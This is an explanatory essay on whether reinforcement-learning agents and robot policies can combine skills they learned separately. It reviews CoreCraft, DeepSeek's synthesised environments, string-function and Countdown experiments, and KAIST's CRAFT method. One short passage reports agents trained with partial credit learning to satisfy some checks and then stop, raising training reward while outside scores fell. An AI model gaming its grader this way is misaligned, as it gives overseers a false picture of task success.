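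Some CoreCraft tasks are simple lookups, such as finding the status of an order, and only the harder tasks require several abilities.

### From a request to a score

In one of the harder tasks, the agent has to check whether the parts in a PC order will work together, and fix the order if they won't. It should first retrieve the order and the catalogue entries for the parts, then notice that the motherboard doesn't fit the case, recommend a different case, work out the new total and set all this out in a structured reply. The steps depend on one another, so if the agent picks the wrong case, the total will be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

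Another language model grades the final reply against a rubric, which is a checklist that human experts wrote for that task. Each item is specific enough to check, such as whether the reply points out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. The reward used in training is the share of items satisfied:

r = items satisfied / items in the rubric

Suppose the rubric for the PC order has five items and the reply gets only the total wrong. The reward is 0.8, but the task still counts as a failure in the published pass rates because a pass requires meeting every item.

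### The training run

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a language model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks and held out another 150. They used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the company. In the standard version of GRPO, attempt i receives the score

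Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with positive scores and less likely to repeat those from attempts with negative scores. If the 16 attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, an attempt that earned 0.8 gets a positive score even though it failed the task. The model learns nothing when all 16 attempts earn the same reward, and partial credit makes this rarer.

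The run lasted one epoch, meaning one pass through the training tasks, or about 16,000 attempts.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out CoreCraft tasks | New support tasks at the same company | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| BFCL Simple | Make a single function call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Make several function calls in one turn | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serve customers of a different shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
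| Toolathlon | Complete long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The 150 held-out tasks came from a random split, so they share the company, tools and policies of the training tasks. They test whether the agent can do new tasks in a familiar world, but not whether it can combine skills it had only practised separately, because the split did not keep any skills apart during training.

Toolathlon is the most interesting of the outside tests because its 108 tasks, which include grading coursework and managing servers, have little to do with PC parts. Mehta and colleagues ran it three times. After training, the agent solved 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10, but the number it solved at least once rose only from 32 to 38. So training seems mainly to have made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. The agent also averaged 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9,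 perhaps because it checked its work more often.

This is good evidence of transfer, but the agent may not have become any better at combining skills. The agent scored 91.5% on single function calls before training and 93.5% after. A Toolathlon task takes around 20 turns. If each turn succeeded independently at those rates, the agent would complete 17% of such tasks before training and 26% after, which is close to the real improvement. The match is partly luck, since turns differ in difficulty and agents can correct their mistakes. Still, small improvements in separate skills can add up to a large improvement on long tasks, or on tasks graded by a rubric that requires every item.

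### Three untested explanations

Mehta and colleagues suggest three reasons for the transfer. CoreCraft's tasks are diverse and difficult, because the designers built the world around the tasks instead of making it as large as possible. Experts wrote the rubrics, which makes the reward more informative. And the work resembles real office work, so the agent learns professional habits that are useful elsewhere.

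They did not test whether removing any one of these ingredients changes the result. They leave this to future work and propose comparing CoreCraft with versions that have synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or less complex records. All six authors work at Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data and includes CoreCraft in its suite of environments. Like Mechanize, Surge has a commercial interest in the conclusion that carefully made environments are worth paying for.

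Some outside evidence goes against the third explanation. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in one of four text-based worlds at a time and tested it in the others. Training in one world usually made the model worse in the rest. For example, training on household chores cut its success rate at online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. But realism did not explain which worlds did the least damage. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other abilities better than training in the household simulator did.

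The training worlds that did less harm to performance in other worlds tended to give the agent more information to read and to require longer plans. Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant details to what the agent observed, such as a monitor in the house showing a shopping page. This raised average success in the other worlds by 6% to 43% in relative terms. CoreCraft's clutter may therefore have helped more than its realism, though four worlds and one small model are too little evidence to be sure.

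### DeepSeek's many small environments

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding tasks to a fixed world mostly improves an agent's competence under that world's rules, and that an agent needs many worlds with different rules to adapt to new ones. CoreCraft's results on Toolathlon count against a strong version of this view. A developer might still get more transfer by spreading the same effort over many worlds, as DeepSeek did for the synthesised part of its training data.

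The synthesised environments for *DeepSeek-V3.2* had only two or three tasks each, while CoreCraft has more than a thousand tasks in one world. An AI agent built the environments. Starting from a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the internet, stored them in a database and wrote tools for using them. It then proposed a simple task and made it harder in stages. For each task it also wrote a solution and a program to check answers, so no expert had to write a rubric.

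Tasks in these small environments can still require several abilities at once. In the trip-planning example, if the hotel on the second night costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost no more than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. A cheaper hotel relaxes these limits. The agent must therefore search for options while tracking how each choice restricts the others. GPT-5 solved 62% of 50 sampled synthesised tasks on its first attempt, while an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%.

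Training on these tasks improved DeepSeek's results on three outside benchmarks, including τ²-Bench, where CoreCraft training also helped. We can't tell from these results which approach is better, because the two teams started from different models, used different numbers of tasks and reported different parts of the benchmark.

Large collections may not be necessary. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports using only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks to outperform its rivals on a function-calling benchmark, although its scores rose as the number of environments increased from 50.

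Environments can also interfere with each other when an agent trains on several at once. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a pool of 200 small environments that used images and text. With total computation fixed, adding environments did not steadily improve performance. They also compared separate with joint training on two versions of the same environments, one with pictures and one with the same information as text. Joint training lowered average scores by 10.7% with pictures but by only 1.3% with text. The interference therefore came largely from the pictures, not from conflicts between the environments' rules.

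### What reinforcement learning changed in terminal agents

Both strategies start from a model that already has many skills, so it matters what reinforcement learning adds. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, using agents that type commands into a terminal. They hypothesize that earlier training supplies the individual skills, and reinforcement learning mainly teaches the agent when to use them and in what order.

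GPT-5.4 marked which of 60 skills, such as searching files or running a set of tests, an agent used on each of 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Which skills occurred together hardly changed. The similarity between each pair of skills before training had a correlation of 0.83 with their similarity afterwards. But for the similarity between each pair of tasks, based on the skills the agent used on them, the correlation was only 0.27. For example, an agent that usually installed packages and ran tests on the same tasks would probably still do so after training, but perhaps on different tasks.

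This supports the hypothesis, but some of the change could be chance. An agent may solve the same task in different ways on different runs, and the comparison between tasks is more sensitive to this because it uses only 60 skills per task. The figure of 0.27 would be easier to interpret alongside the same measure for two runs of an unchanged agent.

Yao and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent had solved a task. The skills it had used predicted success little better than guessing. Its general habits, such as whether it checked its work or kept repeating itself, were better predictors, but a habit that predicts success doesn't necessarily cause it. When the researchers rewarded agents for checking their work before finishing, the agents checked more often but did no better overall, whereas penalising repetition did help.

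The most relevant result for the 2021 argument is that training on four domains worked almost as well as training on eight. Success on held-out terminal tasks rose from 32.3% to 53.6% with four domains and to 53.9% with eight. Training on only two, debugging and systems work, raised it to 49.2% and also improved performance on data and numerical tasks that the agents had not practised. If an agent already has the component skills, practice at choosing between them in a few domains seems to help in others. However, the two-domain training tasks still required agents to combine skills, so this doesn't show that they could have learned to do so from single-skill practice.

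The terminal study is also relevant to CoreCraft's rubrics. Yao and colleagues found at least one quality problem, such as a weak grader, in over 60% of an existing collection of about 15,000 environments. Agents trained on a filtered set of about 3,500 improved more than agents trained on the full collection, and on one benchmark they improved about twice as much on average. That fits the claim that reliable rewards matter, but the filter also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, so the larger improvement can't be attributed to better grading alone.

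Partial credit can also teach agents to satisfy some of the checks and then stop. This happened in an earlier experiment with unfiltered environments, where agents whose previous training had been narrow earned higher training rewards while their scores on outside benchmarks fell. CoreCraft gives partial credit as well, but the agent trained on it improved on outside benchmarks and took more turns on Toolathlon, so it doesn't seem to have learned the same shortcut.

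### Comparing one rich world with many small ones

A fair comparison would start both groups of agents from the same model and give them the same number of tasks, attempts and tokens. The tasks would have to be about equally hard for that model and graded equally reliably, and the final tests would have to use worlds unlike any in either group's training. The experimenters should also compare the two approaches at equal cost. He and colleagues estimate that buying new worlds gives the best return per dollar until a world costs roughly $40, and a simulated company populated by experts surely costs far more.

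No one appears to have run this comparison with a hand-built world as rich as CoreCraft. The closest test is the one by He and colleagues described earlier, in which training on eight code repositories beat training on one at equal computation. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* found that spreading 20,000 coding problems over four kinds of environment rather than one improved results on maths tests. Both results favour variety, but neither study compared it with a single world designed to demand many abilities.

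Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, generated richer worlds, 64 simulated apps with a median of 144 tools each, and trained 849 models on different mixtures of apps and tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, concentrating them in eight apps worked best, while from 4,096 tasks upwards, spreading them over all 64 apps worked best. CoreCraft's 1,000 training tasks fall between these ranges, so using a single world may have been less of a disadvantage than it would be for a larger project. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment used no fewer than eight apps, and the models learned by imitating a stronger model instead of by reinforcement.

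None of the training tasks used by Szot and colleagues required more than one app. Yet a model with 9 billion parameters, trained on the full set, improved from 26.4% to 77.0% on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks involve combining information across apps. So agents can get much better at working across apps without practising it in this stage of training. But the training tasks already required several tools, and the model could do about a quarter of the AppWorld tasks beforehand, so it may have learned to combine apps earlier.

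## Language models taught single skills and tested on combinations

Szot and colleagues' result is open to doubt about what the language model had learned earlier. Experimenters can reduce this doubt by inventing skills that no text describes. They teach a model each skill separately, without showing it any combinations. They then train one copy of the model further on single skills and another on some of the combinations, and test both on combinations that neither has practised. If the 2021 argument is right, the copy trained only on single skills should often fail.

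### Functions with meaningless names

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its skills from 25 functions that each turn one string of letters into another. One deletes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another adds a string's mirror image to its end, so "abc" becomes "abccba". The operations are ordinary, but they have meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not have learned from its earlier training what each name refers to.

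Each function is an atomic skill, and a composition applies one function to the result of another. The order can change the result. Deleting repeats from "tiheass" and then mirroring gives "tiheassaehit", while mirroring first and then deleting repeats gives "tiheasaehit". A model that performs each function without error on its own can still fail on the composition because it applies them in the wrong order or leaves one out.

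In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B solved problems with single functions whose definitions it could see. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions and trained the model on what was left, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they split the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on the other. The model had learned every function in the tests but had never practised combining any of them.

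Practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. It did far worse on problems that combined functions than independent errors on each function would explain. With only those errors, it would have solved about 81% of problems with two functions and 73% of those with three.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
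| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | About 30% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from about 1% to 15%, although the model's training had never combined more than two.

The wrong answers help explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to problems with three functions. The copy trained on single functions ignored the composition more than half the time, for instance by working through only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in over a third of cases. The copy trained on pairs never ignored the composition. It got 28% of the problems right, and in another 55% it followed the structure correctly but made a mistake inside one of the functions. *Can Language Models Compose Skills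 In-Context?* (2025) points to a similar difficulty in models that learn from examples in the prompt, which have to recognise that a task is a composition and then match each skill to the right step.

On problems combining five functions, a copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning on both single functions and pairs led the original by 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 with roughly a thousand. With one or two functions, the original caught up when it got many attempts. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning teaches language models nothing new and only makes them produce their best existing answers more often. If so, the original should have caught up on the five-function problems too.

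The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Further practice on single string functions raised this to 20%, and practice that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. Neither kind of practice included reinforcement learning on Countdown. But a model that had practised the pairs without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely.

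This result is about as favourable to the 2021 argument as its supporters could hope for. After practising skills separately, the model was almost unable to combine three of them, but practising some combinations helped it with others, even in a different kind of problem. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks don't divide into skills so neatly.

### Training on single steps and on sequences

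*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using operations on data structures, such as lists. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound problem adds further steps, such as deleting the item at position 0 to get [2, 4, 3], then inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

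One copy of Qwen3-4B trained on single insertions and deletions, and another trained on sequences that mixed the two, for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. The copy trained on single operations got better at them but gained little or nothing on the mixed sequences. The copy trained on sequences improved substantially on them and was about as good at single operations as the first copy. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

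Practice at whole tasks therefore also teaches the parts, but practice at the parts helps much less with the whole. The gap was smallest when a sequence repeated one operation and grew when the model had to switch between two. It was largest for a task that splits a list into halves, works on each half separately and then merges the results. Every copy was nearly perfect at the individual operations in that task. But as the lists got longer, the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero accuracy on the full task. The copy trained on the whole task did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

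The same number of training steps doesn't give quite the same amount of practice, because one sequence of ten operations contains ten chances to practise an operation. That could explain some of the difference on the insertion and deletion sequences, but it can't easily explain the collapse on the splitting task, where the individual operations were already easy for every copy.

He, Li and colleagues explain the inequality with a bound. Let ε be the model's average error rate on single-step problems, and let q(c) be the share of those problems that present situation c, meaning a particular operation on a particular input. Let μₜ(c) be the chance that a solution to a compound problem is in situation c at step t, if it has made no mistake so far. For a problem with T steps, they show that

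chance of failure ≤ C · ε, where C is the largest value of [μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c) over all situations c.

Suppose a model always fails on lists with two equal neighbours and never fails otherwise. If such lists make up 1% of the single-step problems, its single-step accuracy is 99%. Now suppose that each step of a ten-step problem has a 20% chance of involving such a list. C is then at least (10 × 0.2) / 0.01 = 200, so the bound is at least 200 × 0.01 = 2, which guarantees nothing. The model would finish only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the ten-step problems.

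The guarded pool described earlier is a more extreme case, because q(c) is zero there and the bound doesn't apply. The splitting task has a similar gap, because the model must choose which half to work on next, and single-step problems never involve that choice.

Reasoning from combinations to single skills is simpler. If a mistake at the first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that solves 80% of compound problems must get the first step right at least 80% of the time. Good performance on compound problems then guarantees fairly good performance on the kinds of step that can come first.

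### Joining problems that already exist

Familiar mathematics is a useful check on these results, because a language model has already seen a great deal of text in which one calculation feeds another. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined ordinary problems into compound ones. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the answer, labelled X, is 7. The second problem asks the solver to simplify an expression that contains the number 1. They replace the 1 with Y and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The solver now has to finish the first problem before starting the second, but the second problem's answer is unchanged, so a program can still check it.

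Xu and colleagues originally wanted to get more use out of a fixed set of problems. A model learns nothing from problems it solves on every attempt, and in one run these grew to about three quarters of a 12,000-problem set. Joining two easy problems makes a harder one without anyone having to write it, and they made about 199,000 pairs from the same 12,000 problems.

Two copies of each model were then tested on three problems joined together. One copy had trained on the separate problems and the other on pairs.

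| Model size (parameters) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

The results in the right-hand column support the value of compound training, but those in the left-hand column are evidence against a strong version of the 2021 argument. Models trained on separate problems solved 40 to 70% of the triples, whereas the model trained on single string functions solved almost none. The models in Xu and colleagues' experiment had probably learned to carry results from one step to the next before this training began. Part of the advantage of training on pairs may come from the slightly odd wording of joined problems, which only one copy of the model had encountered before.

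Two further comparisons show that training on pairs of problems beat ordinary training only when the model had to work out the first result and use it in the second problem. On six benchmarks of ordinary questions, mostly in maths and science, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% after training on separate problems and 30.3% after training on an equal number of linked pairs. The average was 24.8% when Xu and colleagues printed the same problems together without linking them, and 28.0% when they kept the link but told the model the intermediate value.

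Their experiment with physics comes close to comparing side-by-side training with combined training. Mixing physics and maths problems in one training set gave an average score of 26.8%, training on maths and then physics gave 29.5%, and joining a physics problem to a maths problem gave 32.6%. The joined set was very large, at about 141,000 problems, which may account for some of its lead. But joining also beat mixing, by 25.7% to 23.0%, in a smaller experiment with 10,000 problems from several sciences. These tests used ordinary questions, so they measure transfer. The results suggest that combined practice can be worthwhile even when an agent only needs to do separate tasks well.

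### Longer problems and new combinations

A problem with more steps is harder even if the steps don't have to be combined in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, object that earlier work, including Yuan and colleagues', treats composition as simply chaining more skills together. They used the arithmetic puzzle Countdown to study the number of steps separately from how the steps are combined.

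To test the effect of puzzle length, they trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on longer ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models solved 68 to 75% of those with five numbers and 41 to 45% of those with six.

To test new combinations, the researchers kept the length fixed and removed one form of expression, A/B + C, from training, along with every four-number expression built from it, such as A/B + C + D. Before training, the smallest model could write expressions of these forms but very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed one. After reinforcement learning on the other forms, it used the missing ones correctly, learning the three-number form before the longer ones.

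So models can learn to combine skills in new ways, and the improvement doesn't come only from handling longer problems better. But the training set still contained many other expressions that mixed division with addition. Like XLand's held-out games, the experiment shows that practice with some combinations helps with others. It doesn't test what a model could do after practising each operation alone.

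The objection applies only partly to the string functions. Going from two functions to three or four does mix length with composition. But the 64% score on pairs came from problems of the same length as the training problems, with functions the model had never combined before, which is a new combination by Park and colleagues' own definition.

They also found that the arrangement of a problem can matter as much as its length. The smallest model's answers were correct 88% of the time when they divided one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when they divided one number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). A language model writes from left to right, so it must write "A divided by" before the difficult part. The gap was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model (91% against 80%).

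### Skills that have to be merged

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 500 problems for each of two mathematical skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. They chose test problems that a model could not solve by applying one skill and then the other.

Accuracy on single skills often passed 69%. On a puzzle about rotating polygons, it rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combinations, most gains were around six points or less, and there was no gain when greatest common divisors were combined with polynomial roots. Each of these tests had only 20 to 50 problems, so six points is one to three problems. The small gains and some of the differences between combinations might be noise.

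The pair with no gain shows how difficult such a test can be. In Sun and colleagues' example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the real roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. But the only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and the real roots of the second are 2 and −2. A model that found all the real roots and compared them would conclude that the polynomials had no common factor. To succeed, it has to recognise that the idea of a common divisor also applies to polynomials, which neither kind of practice teaches.

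Sun and colleagues suggest that combining works when the two skills are conceptually close, based on an experiment in which they replaced the training skills. On one combination, training on the original pair raised accuracy from 5% to 20%, while replacing both skills lowered it to 2%. On another, the original pair raised accuracy from 30% to 38%, and replacing both lowered it to 12%. However, with the replacements, the model no longer practised the skills being tested. The experiment therefore supports the same conclusion as the Countdown result, that a model needs the component skills, but shows little about how similar those skills have to be.

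*OMEGA* reports that reinforcement learning hardly helps models combine skills, while Yuan and colleagues report that it helps a great deal. Yuan and colleagues think the likely reason is that Sun and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, rewarded only single skills. When Yuan and colleagues did the same, their model failed too. Their explanation is good but incomplete, because nobody has shown that rewarding some merged problems of the *OMEGA* kind would help with others. That kind of generalization may be harder than learning to pass a result from one function to the next.

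### What the model could already do

A more direct disagreement concerns whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has never seen any. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results wrapping round to 0 after 10, and scrambled the numbers' names to make the task unfamiliar. A compound problem might require the model to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1, and then the number that gives 1 when added to that answer, which is 0.

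Researchers trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions. One copy's training included two-part problems, while the other's contained only single-part problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies on problems with three to five parts. The copy that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all, although it had the individual skills.

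Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that this is in tension with the string-function experiment, where the first stage also contained no compositions. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments started reinforcement learning at different difficulties. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, and their figures suggest that the model could already solve some of these, since even a model that only imitated its own solutions reached 15%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three parts, which a much smaller model may never have solved, and if every attempt fails there is nothing to reinforce. They could test this by starting the second copy on two-part problems.

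If that is right, the order of training matters as well as its content. In *Composition-RL*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on single problems, then pairs, then triples averaged 36.4% on the six ordinary benchmarks, while one trained only on triples averaged 29.8%. The first model also had more training in total, so the difference can't be attributed to order alone.

It is hard to know what data these models were trained on before the experiment. Llama 3.1 had not been trained on func_16, but its training data surely included code in which one function acts on the result of another. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this uncertainty by training a model from scratch on known data, which consists of short rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning then enabled the model to solve held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even when allowed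 many more attempts. Those rare solutions are consistent with reinforcement learning needing a few early successes, and the initial training did include chains of rewrites.

Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning in several of these experiments. In the symbol-rewriting study, a model that imitated its own correct solutions improved early and then stalled, as the string-function model had. When He, Li and colleagues trained a model on written solutions to insertion and deletion problems, it did well at the lengths it had practised but much worse on longer ones. Performance fell less with reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that reinforcement learning encourages models to reuse familiar steps in new arrangements, whereas imitation tends to tie them to the solutions they were shown. The weakness of Gato and other agents that learned mainly by imitation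 at new tasks may therefore come partly from the training method, and not only from training in separate worlds.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning is good at teaching a model which method to use. They showed one copy of a model two ways of solving problems, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. At first it chose between them roughly at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, its accuracy on those problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. A copy that knew only the forward method barely improved, from 57.0% to 58.3%, and never discovered the backward one.

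### From text problems to worlds

An agent in a world must usually notice for itself that a situation calls for more than one skill. At the guarded pool, for example, nothing tells the agent to consider its thirst and the opponent together. A text problem such as f(g(x)) shows which skills to use and in what order, yet the model trained on single functions still followed only half of the instruction most of the time. In this respect, separate training probably leaves an agent worse off than these experiments suggest.

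The text problems also mostly require skills to be used one at a time. One function finishes before the next begins, whereas an agent weighing thirst against danger has to track both and change its plan as either changes. He, Li and colleagues' splitting task is somewhat closer to this because the model must combine results from separate branches, and training on single steps did worst on that task. Choosing between forward and backward reasoning resembles choosing between walking on and fighting, except that the best reasoning method depends on one visible feature of the problem.

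On the other hand, mistakes can be easier to correct in a training world. A wrong letter early in a string usually ruins the answer, while an agent that sets off in the wrong direction can often see its mistake and turn round. Near-zero scores on long chains of functions therefore don't imply near-zero scores on tasks of similar length in a world.

He, Li and colleagues ran a small test closer to an agent's work, in which models turned requests into calls to software functions. Training on requests that needed one call again transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked well for both. But many of the calls were independent, such as looking up the weather in different cities, so the result doesn't show one skill shaping the use of another.

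What a model has learned beforehand also matters. Every model except those in the symbol-rewriting study had already been trained on a large body of text, while Neural MMO's agents had not. Hill and colleagues' agents also began with random weights and still managed new pairings of verbs and objects, but their training was more like practice with pairs of functions than with single ones. The models in these experiments have at most 30 billion parameters, and a leading model may already be able to combine most of the skills that people write about. It would need combined practice more for skills that never appeared together in its training text.

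If the string-function result carries over, developers may not need a world as elaborate as Neural MMO to provide that practice. They could start by adding an opponent to the pond world, much as Xu and colleagues combined existing problems. However, training on pairs of abilities probably would not prepare an agent for a world that requires five faculties at once, since the model trained on pairs of functions solved 64% of new pairs but only 15% of problems with four functions.

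## Robots asked for combinations of skills they were not shown

A robot that can pick up ten kinds of object and put things down in ten places has 20 skills, but people could ask it to do 100 chores. Teaching a chore usually means steering the arm through it dozens of times, and few laboratories can do that for all 100. Ten chores, each with a different kind of object and a different place, would cover all 20 skills. The robot could then do the other 90 only if its policy can recombine what it has learned.

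In a 2026 test with coloured cubes and plates, policies that had practised every skill they needed failed at over 90% of new combinations. But in another study that year, a robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, although its developers had never collected a demonstration of that task.

### From pictures and instructions to movements

Both studies use vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes in pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and it outputs the next 50 steps of movement, which last one second on most of the robots used. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and then the model predicts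 again from new pictures.

Like Gato, these models learn mainly by imitation, in this case by copying people who steer the robot. A laboratory with its own robot and tasks usually fine-tunes an existing model by training it a little more on a small set of new demonstrations.

### Four cubes and four plates

*Same Scene, Different Task* describes an experiment at KAIST, a South Korean university, on fine-tuning and new combinations. The researchers put four cubes and four plates on a simulated table, with one of each in red, blue, green and yellow. Each instruction names a cube and a plate, so there are 16 combinations. The researchers demonstrated the four with matching colours 50 times each and held out the other 12. The 200 demonstrations still include picking up every cube and placing something on every plate.

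The researchers fine-tuned every part of three models: π0 and π0.5, which are predecessors of π0.7, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. The models succeeded at 98.8 to 100% of the matching combinations and 1.1 to 8.4% of the others. A model that picked up the right cube and then chose a plate at random would succeed about a quarter of the time, so these models were making a systematic mistake.

The matching colours are the likely cause. In every demonstration, the colour of the cube matched the colour of the plate, so a policy could ignore half of the instruction without making an error in training. After the pick, it could ignore the other half too, since every training picture of a blue cube in the gripper led to the blue plate. The KAIST researchers call this a vision shortcut, because the policy uses the picture instead of the instruction. The table layout probably made the shortcut easier to learn,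 as each cube started in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate.

The agent at the guarded pool had practised its skills in separate worlds, whereas each of these demonstrations required two skills in a single episode. The policies still didn't learn to recombine the skills, because the skills always came in the same pairs. This is a problem for a simple reading of the 2021 argument, which says it is enough for a task to demand several abilities at once.

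### Evidence for the shortcut

The researchers tested the explanation by keeping the picture the same and changing only the instruction. In one case, the picture showed a robot placing a cube on the red plate, and they told π0.5 to place the cube on each of the four plates in turn. After full fine-tuning, the predicted movements largely overlapped, whichever plate the instruction named.

They also found a gap in models that other people had fine-tuned and released. These models had trained on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household chores that includes six tasks of picking something up and putting it somewhere. Four released models averaged 89 to 97% success on those six tasks and 2 to 51% on five new pairings of the same objects and destinations. When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 put it on the rack, as it had in training. When a model completed the wrong task, that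 task was nearly always one from training with the same object or the same destination. With no instruction, π0.5 turned on the stove in one trial and put a bowl on a plate in another.

The shortcut doesn't explain every failure. Three of the four models completed nothing recognisable in about a third of their attempts, and in some of these they never grasped the object.

In *AC-VLA*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap with a larger set of new LIBERO tasks. π0.5 scored 98.5% on the trained tasks in one group and 46.6% on 20 recombined ones. They suspected that the gap came from the robot's wrist camera, which gives a close view of whatever the gripper is holding. They hid that view during training while the gripper was closed, and added copies of the demonstrations cut into shorter pieces, each with its own instruction. This raised π0.5's score on the recombined tasks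 to 73.3%, but the main comparison includes both changes, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Splitting up the demonstrations may not help much by itself. The KAIST researchers trained π0.5 only on separate picks and placements, then gave it the right two instructions in order. It succeeded at 25.7% of the new cube combinations, which is better than 8.4% but still poor. A likely reason is that the separate clips still contain the shortcut, since the robot is holding a green cube in every clip of a placement on the green plate.

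### Changing the instruction but not the picture

The KAIST researchers' own remedy is a training method called CRAFT. It uses counterfactual examples, in which the picture comes from a real demonstration but the instruction asks for something that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a recording shows the robot carrying the blue cube to the blue plate. CRAFT then works as follows:

1. It changes the instruction to ask for the green plate. No recording shows the right movement for this picture and this instruction.
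2. From the picture and the new instruction, the model computes an internal code for the skill it needs now, which should be "place on the green plate".
3. CRAFT finds another recording in which the robot did place something on the green plate.
4. It combines the code from the second step with the picture from this other recording, and trains the model to predict the movement that the robot made there.

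The prediction will be accurate only if the code represents the green plate. During this exercise, CRAFT freezes the part of the network that produces movements, so the model can reduce its error only by computing a better code. It has to use the instruction to identify the plate, even with a blue cube in view.

Sometimes the change affects only a later part of the chore. If the robot is still reaching for the blue cube when the instruction switches to the green plate, it should keep reaching, so CRAFT trains the model to predict the original movement. π0.5 succeeded at 84.2% of new combinations when trained on both kinds of example, 14.7% without this second kind, and 0.4% without the first.

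| New combinations | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skills, full fine-tuning | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Two skills, CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| Three skills, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Three skills, CRAFT | 62.6% | 40.7% | 31.9% |

The models kept most of their skill at the matching combinations, scoring 94 to 99% in the two-skill test. CRAFT also worked on a real robot arm. Given 20 demonstrations of each matching combination, π0.5 completed 43 of 60 attempts at new combinations with CRAFT, compared with 9 of 60 after ordinary fine-tuning. Each version completed 19 of 20 attempts at the matching combinations.

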